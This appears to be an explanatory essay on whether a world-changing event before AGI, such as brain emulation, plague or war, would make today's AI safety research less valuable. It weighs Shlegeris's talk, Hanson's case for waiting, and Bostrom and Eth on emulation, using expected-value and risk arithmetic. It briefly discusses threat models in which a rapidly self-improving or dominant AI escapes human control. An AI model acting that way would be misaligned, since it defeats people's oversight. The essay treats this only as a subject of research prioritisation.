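# Would a Major Transformation Before AGI Make Today's AI Safety Research Less Valuable?

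## What is the question, and who raised it?

Much AI safety research is meant to prepare for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do all the kinds of intellectual work people do. But something else might transform the world first, such as a war, an engineered plague, or the ability to run copies of human brains on computers. If people had good reason to expect such an upheaval before AGI, should they put less effort into AI safety research now?

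In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020), Buck Shlegeris argued that a major transformation before AGI would make today's AI safety research less valuable. Shlegeris was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, and he later moved to Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The piece is an edited transcript of a talk he gave on 19 January 2020 to the Stanford club for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. It appeared on the movement's online forum on 13 February, and the same day a reader with the username adamShimi replied that such a transformation need not make the research less valuable.

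### What the terms mean

Shlegeris defined AGI loosely as something that can do all the smart things humans do, and added the condition that it be cheap. He thought a machine that did a person's intellectual work for $500,000 an hour, roughly his guess at the highest wage anyone earns, would hardly change the world. Life would get interesting at $100 an hour, about the cost of a well-trained professional in a rich country, and wild at $10.

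AI safety research aims to make advanced AI do what people intend and not cause catastrophe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious use or malfunction. They use "misalignment" for an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Shlegeris had in mind a narrow part of the work on misalignment, the technical questions that researchers can ask today and whose answers would make AGI go better when it comes.

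Whole-brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). A simulation only has to match the brain's output, while an emulation must also produce that output through the same inner workings, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. To build an emulation, researchers would record the activity of the living brain, map its wiring after death, and fit a computer model to both.

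An emulated person could do all the intellectual work a person does, so it seems to be an AGI by the definition above. One commenter, Denise_Melchin, raised this problem. Linch, who had helped edit the transcript, guessed that Shlegeris meant "AGI" to refer to the machines for which technical safety research is likely to be directly useful. Making emulations safe would be a different job, because researchers could rely on human values, introspection and the psychology literature. This distinction is good enough for the argument, though it depends on the kind of mind involved and not on what the machine can do.

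### A test for a "big deal"

Shlegeris first encountered the case for AI safety as a teenager, as a simple argument that powerful AI would transform the world and nobody knows how to make it safe, so somebody should find out. He came to think this argument was incomplete because it didn't consider whether another technology might transform the world first. If AI were 500 years away and emulation or nanotechnology were 20 years away, he thought, then obviously nobody should be working on AI safety, but the simple argument would still lead to the conclusion that somebody should.

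A member of the audience took the numbers as a forecast. Shlegeris answered that they were hypothetical and that he did not expect emulation within 20 years. But he said that if he thought emulation was coming sooner than AI, he "would de-prioritize AI safety work".

The second statement is much stronger than the first. Shlegeris also said that he found it very hard to do research that helps the world more than 50 years from now, and that he would rethink his career if he learned that AGI was further off than that. The 500-year example would therefore work even without emulation. The remark about de-prioritising depends only on emulation coming before AGI. If AGI were 25 years away and emulation 20, he would apparently still turn to something else.

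His reason depends on what he meant by a "big deal". An event is a big deal if it is foolish to make plans that have concrete phases after it. By analogy, if he knew that aliens would invade in a year, almost all of his five-year plans would be bad, however sensible they look now. In a note added after the talk, he pointed to a related definition by Holden Karnofsky, who calls AI "transformative" if it brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's definition is based on the size of the change rather than its effect on planning, so a very large change that took a century could meet it but might not meet Shlegeris's, because most people's plans might remain intact.

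An "earlier transformation" is an event that passes Shlegeris's test and comes before AGI. According to the argument, today's safety research is a plan whose benefits come when someone builds AGI. If an earlier transformation happens, those benefits come after it. Concrete plans should not extend past such an event, so the research is a poor plan and the effort should go elsewhere, perhaps into the transformation itself.

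Another point in the talk has less to do with planning. Shlegeris opened by claiming that AGI would be a big deal "if it showed up here", and a listener asked why he had said "here". He said that he wanted to exclude worlds very different from the present one. He thought AGI would be a much smaller deal in a world that already had emulations. Either problem can exist without the other. Uncertainty about the future makes it hard to aim the research well, while a smaller role for AGI makes success less valuable even if the research is aimed perfectly.

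### The rival events

Shlegeris asked the audience what else might qualify. They suggested widespread genetic engineering, nuclear war, nuclear fusion (which could start a war by upsetting the balance of power), plague, famine, climate change and a supervolcano. One person proposed a proof that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Shlegeris thought this would matter only if it came with a very fast algorithm, and that such an algorithm would be close to AGI anyway. He added what he called "sketchy dystopias", regimes with immortal rulers, perfect surveillance and reliable lie detection. He saw no technical barrier to any of these. Late in the Q&A, he said that raising human intelligence also belonged on the list.

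He then ranked the main candidates by how likely each was to upset his claim that AGI would be the next big deal:

1. biological risks of various kinds
2. stable dystopias, nuclear or great-power war, and whole-brain emulation, all on one level
3. climate change
4. supervolcanoes and asteroids

His reasoning about the bottom of the list is more solid. Natural disasters on that scale are rare in the Earth's history, and he understood that experts thought climate change was unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. He ranked biological risk first, but still thought AGI was more likely to arrive sooner, because a great many people have jobs building powerful machine-learning systems and very few clever people devote their lives to killing everyone. On nuclear war, he pointed out that nuclear weapons had already existed for decades. He declined to discuss genetic engineering, so it is not ranked.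 He said of emulation only that it did not seem likely to happen that soon.

The list is an odd mix. Most of the entries are catastrophes, and Shlegeris's thought was partly that preventing anything that might kill a billion people is a plausible alternative to working on AI safety. That argument is about competing uses of effort, and it would have some force even if the catastrophe didn't affect the value of safety research. Emulation is different because it need not be a disaster, and it matters to the argument mainly because the world would be so strange afterwards.

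### Where the claim sits, and what 60% means

In the talk, Shlegeris set out five "cruxes", beliefs that would change his mind about his job if they turned out false. He estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Estimate |
|---|---|
| AGI would be a big deal if it arrived in a world like this one | 95% |
| AGI is plausibly less than 50 years away, and is the next big deal | 60% |
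| Thinking ahead about AGI can do good | 70% |
| People will use good solutions if they have them | 70% |
| His own research is the useful kind | 50% |

These figures multiply to about 14%, which he said was somewhat lower than his real enthusiasm for the work. He admitted that the third figure was more of a weighting than a probability.

Earlier in the talk, Shlegeris had put the chance of AGI within 50 years at about 70%. He based this partly on Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. The rule assumes that each year has the same unknown chance of success, and starts by treating every possible value of that chance as equally likely. After *n* years without success, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). With 60 years of AI research behind and 50 years ahead, that is 50/111, or 45%; Shlegeris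 said around 40%. He went higher because far more talented people were entering the field than before. The commenter omernev objected that with so few observations, the answer depends mostly on the starting assumption. That objection is fair, and the 70% is a considered hunch.

Shlegeris's 60% combines two claims, that AGI is fairly soon and that nothing else comes first, so the remaining 40% is not his estimate of the chance that another transformation comes first. Taken literally, his figures give a 70% chance that AGI arrives within 50 years and a 60% chance that it does so before any other transformation. The 10-point gap is the chance that AGI arrives within 50 years but after another transformation. In the other 30% of cases, AGI doesn't arrive in that time, and he did not say how often another transformation comes first in those. His figures therefore put the chance of an earlier transformation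 anywhere from 10% to 40%. He gave them aloud in front of an audience, so they don't support much more precision than that.

The worry about being overtaken also lowers his total only slightly. If the second claim had said only that AGI was less than 50 years away, with a probability of 70%, the product would have been about 16% instead of 14%.

In the comments, reallyeli asked what the 14% refers to. RomeoStevens answered that it was the chance that the claims together favour working on AI over working on something else. On that reading, if the second claim fails, some other job would have been the better choice, but the safety research could still have had some value. The product has no term for whatever value the research might keep.

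### The reply

adamShimi questioned that gap in a comment. The comment first noted that Shlegeris was arguing about whether safety research is the *most* important thing a person could do, not whether anyone should do it at all. Shlegeris called this a good point. On the "big deal" test, adamShimi asked whether we couldn't assume the event has happened, make informed guesses about the world that follows, and plan for it. The model for this was *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson supposes that emulations ("ems") exist and works out from existing science what their society would be like. adamShimi concluded that the only drawback might be increasing uncertainty.

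Shlegeris answered other parts of the comment a week later, but not this one.

The reply seems logically right. A forecast can be conditional on a large event, saying what will happen *if* the event occurs without claiming that it will. People make plans for after an election without knowing who will win. But Shlegeris's test was about plans with concrete phases, not about whether anyone can think past the event. Someone could assume the alien invasion, reason about it carefully, and still have nothing definite to put down for year five. Covering every case would also be hard in practice, because Hanson spent a whole book on one transformation and the list from the talk has about ten. A forecast of the world after emulation is little help with the world after a plague. These problems make the "maybe" in front of "the only cost" an important qualification.

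The exchange mixed three questions that need separate answers. The first is how much of its value today's research would keep if another transformation came before AGI. This retained share is the research's value if something else comes first, divided by its value if AGI comes first. Shlegeris's test points to a share closer to zero, and his remark that AGI would matter less in a world of emulations is a separate reason to lower it. The second question is about method: whether forecasts can reach past the transformation at all. Hanson's book is the obvious place to test this. The third is how much the uncertainty reduces the value of the work. adamShimi conceded that it does but did not estimate the reduction, which could be anything from a small discount to nearly the whole value.

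The answers may differ. A mathematical result might be useful in almost any future, including ones nobody can describe. An excellent forecast might also show that people living after the event would have no use for anything written today.

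## Why might an earlier transformation make present work less valuable?

An earlier transformation could make present work less valuable in four main ways. It could change or shrink the problem that AGI poses. It could leave people with much more knowledge and labour to put into the problem than anyone has now. It could destroy the institutions and research traditions that today's work relies on. Or it could be so important that people should work on it instead of AI safety.

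The last reason lowers the priority of safety research without changing its absolute value. If an engineered plague is likely in ten years and AGI in twenty, a researcher might do more good by working to prevent the plague, even if the survivors could use every safety result that exists today.

Today's safety research can also lose value without becoming a lower priority. If everyone died before AGI arrived, the research would be worth nothing, but so would almost every other plan for the distant future. A chance of extinction therefore lowers the expected value of all these plans by the same proportion and doesn't change their ranking. The exceptions are work that prevents the extinction and work that brings benefits before it.

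### How much value is at stake

Let V0 be the value of today's safety research if AGI is certain to come first. Let p be the chance that another transformation comes first, and r the retained share. With probability 1 − p the research is worth V0, and with probability p it is worth r × V0. The average is

V = (1 − p) × V0 + p × r × V0 = V0 × (1 − p(1 − r))

so the proportion lost is p(1 − r). Take p = 0.4, the highest chance of an earlier transformation that Shlegeris's figures allow. If the research would be useless afterwards (r = 0), 60% of its value remains. If it would keep half its value (r = 0.5), 80% remains. With p = 0.05, 95% remains even if r = 0.

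A small chance of being overtaken therefore can't lower the research's expected value much, even if the research would be useless afterwards. But Shlegeris's remark about de-prioritising safety work referred to a world where he expected emulation to arrive before AI. As p approaches 1, V approaches r × V0, so the share of value that remains depends almost entirely on r.

Both p and r cover a mixture of events. Suppose the 40% consists of a 10% chance of a plague that leaves nothing usable and a 30% chance of emulation that leaves 80% of the value. The plague lowers the expected value by 10% of V0 and emulation lowers it by 6%, so 84% remains. Taking r from the worst event and p from the whole list would overstate the loss.

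Whether someone should change jobs also depends on what else they could do. Suppose a researcher's best alternative is worth 70% of V0 whether or not the earlier transformation happens. If p = 0.4 and r = 0, they should switch, because safety research is then worth only 60% of V0. If r = 0.5, they should stay. A colleague whose best alternative is worth 50% of V0 should stay in both cases.

The answer can also differ for a whole community, because the first few people in a field usually matter more than the next few hundred. Matthew Barnett made a similar point in the comments on Shlegeris's talk. He would want perhaps 20 to 30 people looking into transformative AI even if the chance of it arriving within 50 years were only 2%.

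### The problem may change or shrink

Shlegeris argued that the problem would shrink in a world of emulations. It could instead stay just as big but change, because people after a transformation might build AGI by methods no one has thought of yet.

Barnett doubted that early safety work would apply to the systems eventually built, even without a transformation. He thought that if you had asked someone in 2010 what AI would look like in 2020, the answer would mostly not have helped make the 2020 systems safe. He also thought safety engineering depends on small details that are hard to learn without the design in front of you. If ten ordinary years can make early work this hard to apply, a transformation could presumably make it even harder.

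Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, called brain emulation very unlikely in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* (2019), but said that if it did happen, he would still expect fully artificial intelligence to be overwhelmingly important as soon as the emulations invented it. He could see only two plausible long-run outcomes: either technological development stops forever, or AGI becomes central to everything people and societies do. On this view, a transformation that doesn't stop technological development only postpones the problem.

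This is a good answer to the claim that the problem would shrink, but a weaker one to the claim that it would change, because a problem can stay just as important after today's solutions stop fitting it. Byrnes's list of open questions partly addresses this second claim. One is how to make AGI safe if people build it with methods like today's deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. That question could easily become obsolete. But he also asked what goals an AGI should have and what it would mean for one to follow norms, and people would probably still need answers to those questions.

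### Hanson's case for waiting

Even if the problem stays the same, it might be better to leave it to people who will know more. Hanson made this case in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, and in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), though he was arguing about waiting in general, not only about waiting for a transformation. He agreed that AI would be a big part of the world when it arrived and would deserve a fair bit of effort at some point, but he doubted that the time had come.

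His main reason was that people will know more later. In 2019 nobody knew how advanced AI would be structured, how it would fit into the economy, or on what terms people would buy it. He said that engineers do analyse failures that never happen, but that they usually need a concrete design to do it. For example, the designers of a nuclear plant can ask what happens if a particular pipe bursts and a particular strut breaks, but they can't do much with only an abstract description of a plant.

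The other reason was opportunity cost. Anyone who saves resources now will have more later. At a real return of 5% a year, for example, a dollar grows to about $4.30 in 30 years. Research may also become more useful as AGI gets closer. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Shlegeris said that many safety researchers think work in the year someone builds AGI is five or ten times more important than work now. If both figures were right, saving the dollar would do more than 20 times as much good as spending it today. This assumes that there will be trained people to spend it on, and Shlegeris drew nearly the opposite lesson, that it helps to have a field ready to do such valuable late work.

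Hanson thought field-building could also come too early. He asked AI Impacts to imagine telling people in the year 1000 to deal with today's problems, such as nuclear war, social media addiction and invasions of privacy by the police. Founding a field of nuclear conflict studies then would have been silly, he argued. The time it takes to build a field should roughly match the time until people need it, and here the wait would have been ten or a thousand times too long.

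The example is powerful, but it combines two obstacles to planning. At least one enormous transformation, the Industrial Revolution, and more than 900 years separated the year 1000 from nuclear weapons. Either might have been enough to make planning fail, and we can't tell which from the example. Someone who expects emulation in 2040 and AGI in 2045 has to plan past a transformation, but only about 20 years ahead.

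Hanson still wanted some effort, because somebody has to understand the subject well enough to keep asking whether it's time to start. He thought 100 people thinking abstractly about what might go wrong would probably be enough, and that even ten might be. He also worried that too much early alarm would make the public stop listening. Similarly, enthusiasts have been saying for 50 years that now is the time to colonise space, so people may not believe it when it's true.

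Hanson allowed an exception for AI that arrives suddenly and in one place. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued for such a scenario, known as "foom", in which a single system improves so fast that nobody can influence it once the process starts. If that's right, people can act only beforehand, and since they don't know when the process will start, they have to act now. Hanson accepted this reasoning but thought the scenario unlikely.

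Hanson framed the disagreement around how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. Suppose the average wait for AGI is 200 years. If AGI depends on one big discovery that could come at any time, there is about a half-percent chance of it next year, which may be high enough to justify preparing. If it depends on thousands of small improvements, it might come 10% earlier or later than expected but almost certainly won't come next year. Hanson thought innovation consisted mostly of small improvements. His evidence included the best locomotives since about 1800, where the biggest jumps were a small fraction of the total improvement, and academic citations, where the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total in every field.

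Foom is a weaker reason to do safety research now if another transformation is sure to come first. It gives people a reason to act before AGI, but they could do so in the years between the transformation and AGI. A researcher who was certain that emulation would come first wouldn't need to guard against AGI next year. The argument for starting now depends on the chance, 1 − p, that no other transformation comes first.

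In 2019 Hanson also thought AGI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several, but that estimate is now out of date. In *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If those dates are anywhere near right, Hanson's own rule about fields favours building one now, because people may need it within a few years.

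### What waiting would miss

The rest of Hanson's case still needs an answer, because it doesn't depend on the century. Byrnes agreed that there would be more safety work to do once people were actually building AGI, but he thought there was plenty to do already and that people were already making important decisions. If people learn early that a line of research leads to a dangerous kind of AGI, they can choose another while the first is still decades from working. It's much harder to persuade the whole world not to run working code once somebody has posted it online.

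He also didn't accept that slow progress would make waiting safe. He imagined AI getting more powerful over a decade or two while the accidents got worse each year. People would have plenty of ideas for fixing them, but the fixes wouldn't work or would make the AI less useful. He summed up the danger as a race in which AGI takes *N* years and safety research takes *N* + 5.

People could use the extra labour available after a transformation to build AGI as well as to do safety research. Suppose that, at today's pace, AGI needs 20 more years of work and safety needs 25, and that a transformation then makes both go ten times faster. AGI arrives after two years, and the safety work finishes six months too late. If researchers had completed five of the 25 years of safety work before the transformation, the two would finish together. Extra labour replaces early work only if it goes mostly to safety,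 or if people can delay AGI until the safety work is ready.

Barnett saw the same acceleration as a problem for early work. He noted that a great deal of intellectual progress might happen in a short time during rapid economic growth, so even if AGI were only a few years away, the field's ideas might change greatly before it arrived. Both points can be true, in which case early work would be valuable if it were still relevant, but it would be unusually likely to have become irrelevant.

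Hanson's argument works best for knowledge that would arrive without the safety field's help. In 2020, Convergence Analysis, a group that studied how to improve the long-term future, discussed the difference between learning that happens anyway and learning that comes from doing the research. If brain science will advance regardless, a safety researcher can wait for it, but nobody can learn from an experiment if everyone postpones it.

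Some work also has to happen in order. Toby Ord, a philosopher writing for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, called this "serial depth". Ten times as many people can't always finish a task in a tenth of the time if each step depends on the one before. adamShimi made a similar point about Shlegeris's talk, saying that most breakthroughs build on decades or centuries of quieter research. Ord accepted that some work should wait because people can't see distant risks clearly, but he thought that setting the right course and helping a field grow were worth more if done early.

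Liron Shapira criticized a version of the historical analogy set in the year 1500 in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023). He agreed that controlling something complicated from a distance is hard, but argued that people in 1500 weren't facing something far more intelligent than themselves that was likely to arrive within a decade or two and would probably wipe them out if they failed to control it.

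Only part of this answers Hanson. The danger of extinction is a good reason not to learn by trial and error, but it doesn't show that anyone can do useful work in advance. People in 1500 couldn't have done more about nuclear weapons if the weapons had been more dangerous. The short wait does matter, because people are much more likely to understand a technology that's ten years away than one that's 400 years away. Hanson replied in the comments that Shapira kept assuming a single dominant AI. He argued that such an AI's superior intelligence couldn't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth, because it would become dominant only after pulling far ahead of the others. The two still disagreed sharply when they debated a year later, in July 2024. Shapira reported in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* that he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around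 50% and Hanson put it below 1%.

### Institutions and research traditions may not survive

So far the people after the transformation have been richer and better informed. After a nuclear war they might be neither.

An earlier transformation would matter most for research whose value depends on people and organisations. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who commented on the talk, cared less than Shlegeris about solving the technical problem directly. He valued present research partly because it trains people to solve later problems and makes AI developers more likely to listen to safety researchers. A war could kill those researchers and close the companies that had come to trust them, even if their papers survived. Shah said he would still change his mind about the work if he stopped believing that AGI was plausibly soon and the next big deal.

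Work on AI laws could also lose value. Convergence Analysis reported an argument that the first rules on AI are worth influencing because later rules have to fit around them. But the first rules affect later ones only if the legislature, or a successor to it, still exists after the transformation.

A transformation can make present work less valuable without being a disaster. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Tyler Cowen expects strong AI to require people to rebuild essentially all human institutions. Another transformation on that scale could require the same before AGI arrives. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson considered the fear that the world is stable only because of a fragile mix of culture, institutions and values. He thought people with this fear should worry about change in general, since "Big change can also happen without AI."

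The best reply is that losing the field could make its surviving results more valuable. A clear textbook on AI safety adds little to a world with 10,000 specialists, but it might be very valuable to people who are rebuilding computers and have no specialists. Convergence Analysis argues more generally that if a movement collapses, its causes become more neglected and each bit of later work can do more good. This helps only if somebody finds the textbook and sees why it matters, so the reply applies better to written results than to networks or reputations.

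The collapse of institutions would also spoil Hanson's alternative of investing now and spending later, which depends on banks, property law and trustees who still care about the original purpose. A war that destroys a research institute could easily destroy its endowment too. Convergence Analysis lists the seizure of investments and later holders with different aims among the things a patient donor has to consider.

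### The transformation may deserve the effort instead

Someone could accept every reply so far and still leave AI safety to work on the earlier transformation. Hanson argued that, as a general rule, people thinking about the future should divide their effort among scenarios roughly in proportion to probability, with some extra for those with extreme consequences. He suggested a 20-chapter book with one chapter on AI risk. Byrnes replied that he couldn't think what the other 19 would be about, since he expected almost every future with continued technological progress to lead to AGI.

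Probability alone is a poor guide to where one more person should work. Thousands of capable people may already be trying to prevent a likely disaster, or there may be nothing anyone can do about it. Hanson knew that influence also matters, but he wanted to start with probabilities because he thought people couldn't judge how extreme a scenario was, or how much they could change it, until they had explored it. That seems reasonable for deciding what to explore, but less so for plagues, nuclear war and AI, which people have already explored a good deal.

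Timing is a better argument for working on the earlier event. Nobody can prevent a catastrophe after it has happened, and Convergence Analysis notes that problems with earlier deadlines may deserve priority partly because they will receive less work in total. Dealing with the plague first and then turning to AGI makes sense if the plague is due in ten years and AGI in 40. It fails if AGI is due a year after the plague, because safety researchers would have only that year for their work.

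### When the research could gain value

The formula allows r to be greater than 1. This could happen if a transformation delayed AGI, so good early work had time to become useful.

Suppose AGI is 20 years away and a full safety solution is 25 years away, as in the race Byrnes described. A project today could save two years of safety work. If nothing intervenes, the project helps only a little, because the solution is ready in year 23, three years after AGI arrives. Now suppose a transformation delays AGI by four years, to year 24, without slowing the safety researchers. The project then makes the solution ready a year before AGI instead of a year after, so it is worth far more than it would have been without the transformation.

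A longer delay to AGI would remove the project's advantage. If AGI arrived in year 30, researchers would finish in time even without the project, in year 25. But this holds only if the delay doesn't slow safety research too, and many of the events that would delay AGI would also slow that research.

For example, if p = 0.4 and r = 1.5, then V = V0 × (1 − 0.4 × (1 − 1.5)) = 1.2 × V0, so the chance of an earlier transformation makes today's research 20% more valuable.

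## If brain emulations came first, what would be left of the AGI problem?

Whole-brain emulation is the transformation on Shlegeris's list that people have worked out in most detail, so it's the best test of how much value today's safety research would keep. It also suits his argument better than most, because a world full of emulations (ems) would already be used to digital minds, whereas AGI would be as strange and powerful after a plague as it looks today.

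### Why AGI would matter less, and why it would still come

Anna Salamon's early MIRI talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, gave four reasons why AGI could change the world unusually fast. People could copy it onto all the available hardware, run it on faster hardware, and use many copies of one mind, which would coordinate more easily than strangers do. It could also improve its own design. Ems would already have brought the first three changes, so AGI would mainly add the fourth. Some improvement in design might also have begun with ems. Salamon compared the brain to spaghetti code, which is hard to improve on purpose, but thought people could try variations and copy the ones that worked.

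Firms would also gain less money from AGI, because they could hire an em for little more than the cost of running it instead of paying a human salary.

None of this would delay AGI for long. Salamon said that emulation was "not a stable state", because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. Like Byrnes, she thought the only alternative was for research to stop permanently. Hanson also expected a short em era. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for an MIT group that studies the digital economy, he said it might last only a year or two, after which something else might happen, though he didn't know what.

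He explained the arithmetic in a blog post, *Researcher Returns Diminish*. He thought ordinary AI would need about three centuries to reach human level at past rates of progress. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so that is 20 doublings. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, and an em economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. Fast ems could fit at least a century of experience into each doubling, so those ten months would feel like a thousand years to them.

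A more up-to-date figure makes the em era shorter. If ordinary AI needs only another 20 years at today's pace when ems arrive, it would take one and a third doublings, or about six weeks. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would still experience about 110 years in that time.

So AGI would come soon and be a smaller shock to the economy, but it may not matter much less in the long run. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that the structure of the human brain limits how capable an em can become, and that AGI built from the ground up has no such limit. If that's right, AGI would eventually overtake the ems too, and its safety would matter nearly as much as if ems hadn't come first.

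### Bostrom's two transitions

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether it would be good for emulation to come first. The book is mostly about the control problem, which is how to make sure that an AI much more intelligent than people does what they would want. In *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace went through the chapter point by point for an online reading group.

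Bostrom considered three possible advantages of emulation and had doubts about each. People understand human behavior better than they understand AI, but that wouldn't help much with modified ems, and programmers can design an AI to be understood. Ems would inherit human values, but perhaps only if the copy was more accurate than profitable work required, and humans often aren't very nice. Ems might also improve more slowly than AI once they reached human level, which would give people more time to react, but Bostrom wasn't sure of this, and he worried that a slow rise would leave several powers competing.

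There would still be a second transition, from emulations to AGI. Bostrom expected this to be gentler than going straight to AGI, because emulations would already be fast and numerous, and it's probably easier to control a machine when its controllers are closer to it in ability. The group that developed emulation might also have a long enough lead to build AGI without a race. But the world would first have to survive the arrival of emulations. He thought that emulation probably made the first transition safer, and that its effect on the total risk was unclear.

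Bostrom also thought that trying to build ems might lead to something worse, "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular person. Researchers have to learn a lot about how brains work to emulate one, and AI developers could use part of that knowledge to build neuromorphic AI. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), he predicted that this would probably happen before emulation research produced even a crude, distorted human-like mind. He disliked neuromorphic AI because people could get it to work without really understanding it.

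Eth agreed and drew the relationship between safety and similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve. As an AI design becomes more like a brain, it first gets less safe, because it's messier and harder to give chosen values. Safety rises steeply only when the design is close to a full copy, accurate enough to reproduce human values.

It isn't clear which research would spill over most. Eth pointed out that emulation needs more detail about the brain, while neuromorphic AI needs more understanding of its principles. That makes brain scanning seem safer to fund than models of how neurons compute. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, Hanson instead most wanted to hurry the modelling of brain cells, partly because he thought a single machine was unlikely to suddenly take over the world. Scanning may not be so safe either, since AI developers could train neural networks to imitate recorded brain activity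 years before anyone had scanned a whole brain. Salamon said she was least certain about this part, because better hardware, imaging and neuroscience would all speed up brain-like AI as well as emulation.

The spillover is mostly a reason not to push for emulation. It matters less if ems have already arrived, but it still matters, because Eth accepted that ems might make neuromorphic AI easier to build. The AGI that followed might then be much more brain-like than today's researchers expect.

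### The case that emulation would help

Eth still thought it would be safer for emulation to come first, and so, less firmly, did Salamon.

Eth's main reason was that ems would be better than biological humans at building AGI safely. He drew on Hanson's predictions that typical ems would be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today and, on weaker evidence, more law-abiding and better prepared for disasters. If a team of such ems couldn't build a safe AGI, he argued, biological humans would be even less likely to manage it.

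This holds only if the two teams work under the same conditions. A brilliant team under intense competitive pressure could easily do worse than an ordinary team with 20 years free of it. Eth himself conceded that firms in Hanson's em economy, which is far more competitive than ours, might treat safeguards as luxuries.

Eth also thought the arrival of ems would be fairly safe in itself. Seven billion minds of human-level intelligence already existed, and none had taken over the world. A dangerous em would probably improve itself slowly, so people would have time to stop it.

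Salamon put more weight on the race between developers. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a project with a similar lead got ems first and had the hardware to run them at 1,000 times human speed, its em researchers would have 4,000 years of their own time to work on safety before anyone caught up. But the lead would end as soon as somebody stole a copy of the ems. Hanson expected most ems to fear this kind of theft.

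### Adding up the risks

Some made-up figures show how much work the ems would have to do. Suppose that going straight to AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Suppose that the arrival of ems carries an 8% risk, and that building AGI afterwards carries 15%. The chance of surviving both is 0.92 × 0.85, so the total risk is

1 − 0.92 × 0.85 = 21.8%

Emulation first is slightly worse, even though each transition is safer than going straight to AGI.

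For emulation to be the better order, the risk of AGI after ems has to be below

(A − E) / (1 − E)

where A is the risk of going straight to AGI and E is the risk from the arrival of ems. Here that is 0.12/0.92, or about 13%. The ems would have to cut the danger from AGI by more than a third just to make up for the danger they brought with them. The answer is sensitive to E. If the arrival of ems carried only a 3% risk, AGI could carry 17.5% afterwards. If it carried 15%, AGI would have to be down to about 6%.

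There is some reason to think E could be high. The economist Bryan Caplan argued (Econlib, 2016) that a small risk of conflict with humans in each generation of ems would add up to a very high risk in each human generation, because ems live so fast. At 1,000 times human speed, 40 em generations of 25 years each fit into one calendar year, so a risk of only 0.2% per generation would come to 7.7% in one year and 14.8% in two. Caplan also thought the risk would grow, since ems would soon have an identity and social life of their own. I'd treat the compounding with some caution, because wars also depend on things that happen at human speed, but it does mean that a first month without conflict would offer little reassurance.

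We can use the total risk to decide which order to hope for, but a safety researcher needs to know the risk that AGI itself would pose after ems arrived. In the first example this is 0.92 × 15%, or 13.8%, compared with 20% if AGI comes first. Suppose a research programme today would remove a tenth of the AGI risk in either case. It would reduce the risk by 2 percentage points if AGI came first and by 1.38 points if ems did, so the retained share *r* is 0.69, which is a fairly small loss for such a large transformation.

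But ems would do safety research too. If they would have found most of the programme's results anyway, the programme might remove only a hundredth of the remaining risk, and *r* would drop to 0.069. So the value of today's work depends much more on how much research the ems would do than on how much they would shrink the problem.

### How much research would ems do?

The online dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan to speed up AI safety research by uploading safety researchers and running them faster than biological humans. How well this would work depends mostly on the price of an emulation.

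Hanson assumed that ems would be cheap. In the MIT interview, he said they would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, most would be copies of the best few hundred humans, and their wages would barely cover the cost of existing. According to the summary of *The Age of Em*, the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, up to about a million times human speed. A faster em would therefore do a year's worth of thinking sooner for about the same cost, which matters for research where each step depends on the one before.

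By contrast, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, estimates that one em would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The main problem is memory, because the computer has to track the state of each of the brain's roughly 170 trillion connections between neurons. The chip estimate may be too low, since the 3 to 5 petabytes of memory in the memo would fill about 37,500 to 62,500 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

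More money wouldn't buy much more speed either. The computer has to update the neurons every tenth of a millisecond of the em's time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, each step has 20 microseconds, and the neuron calculations alone take about 11. At ten times, each step would have only 10, which is too few, so the author put the limit at around five times human speed.

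Suppose 1,000 ems worked on safety during a ten-month em era in Hanson's world. By the memo's figures, 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 20 ems for roughly $7 billion a year.

| | Hanson's ems | Ems on 2026 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with a human | 1,000 times | up to 5 times |
| Ems working on safety | 1,000 | 20 |
| Researcher-years in ten months | about 830,000 | about 83 |

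A thousand biological researchers would do about 830 years of work in the same ten months. Hanson's ems would make those researchers almost irrelevant, while the memo's ems would add work equal to a tenth of theirs.

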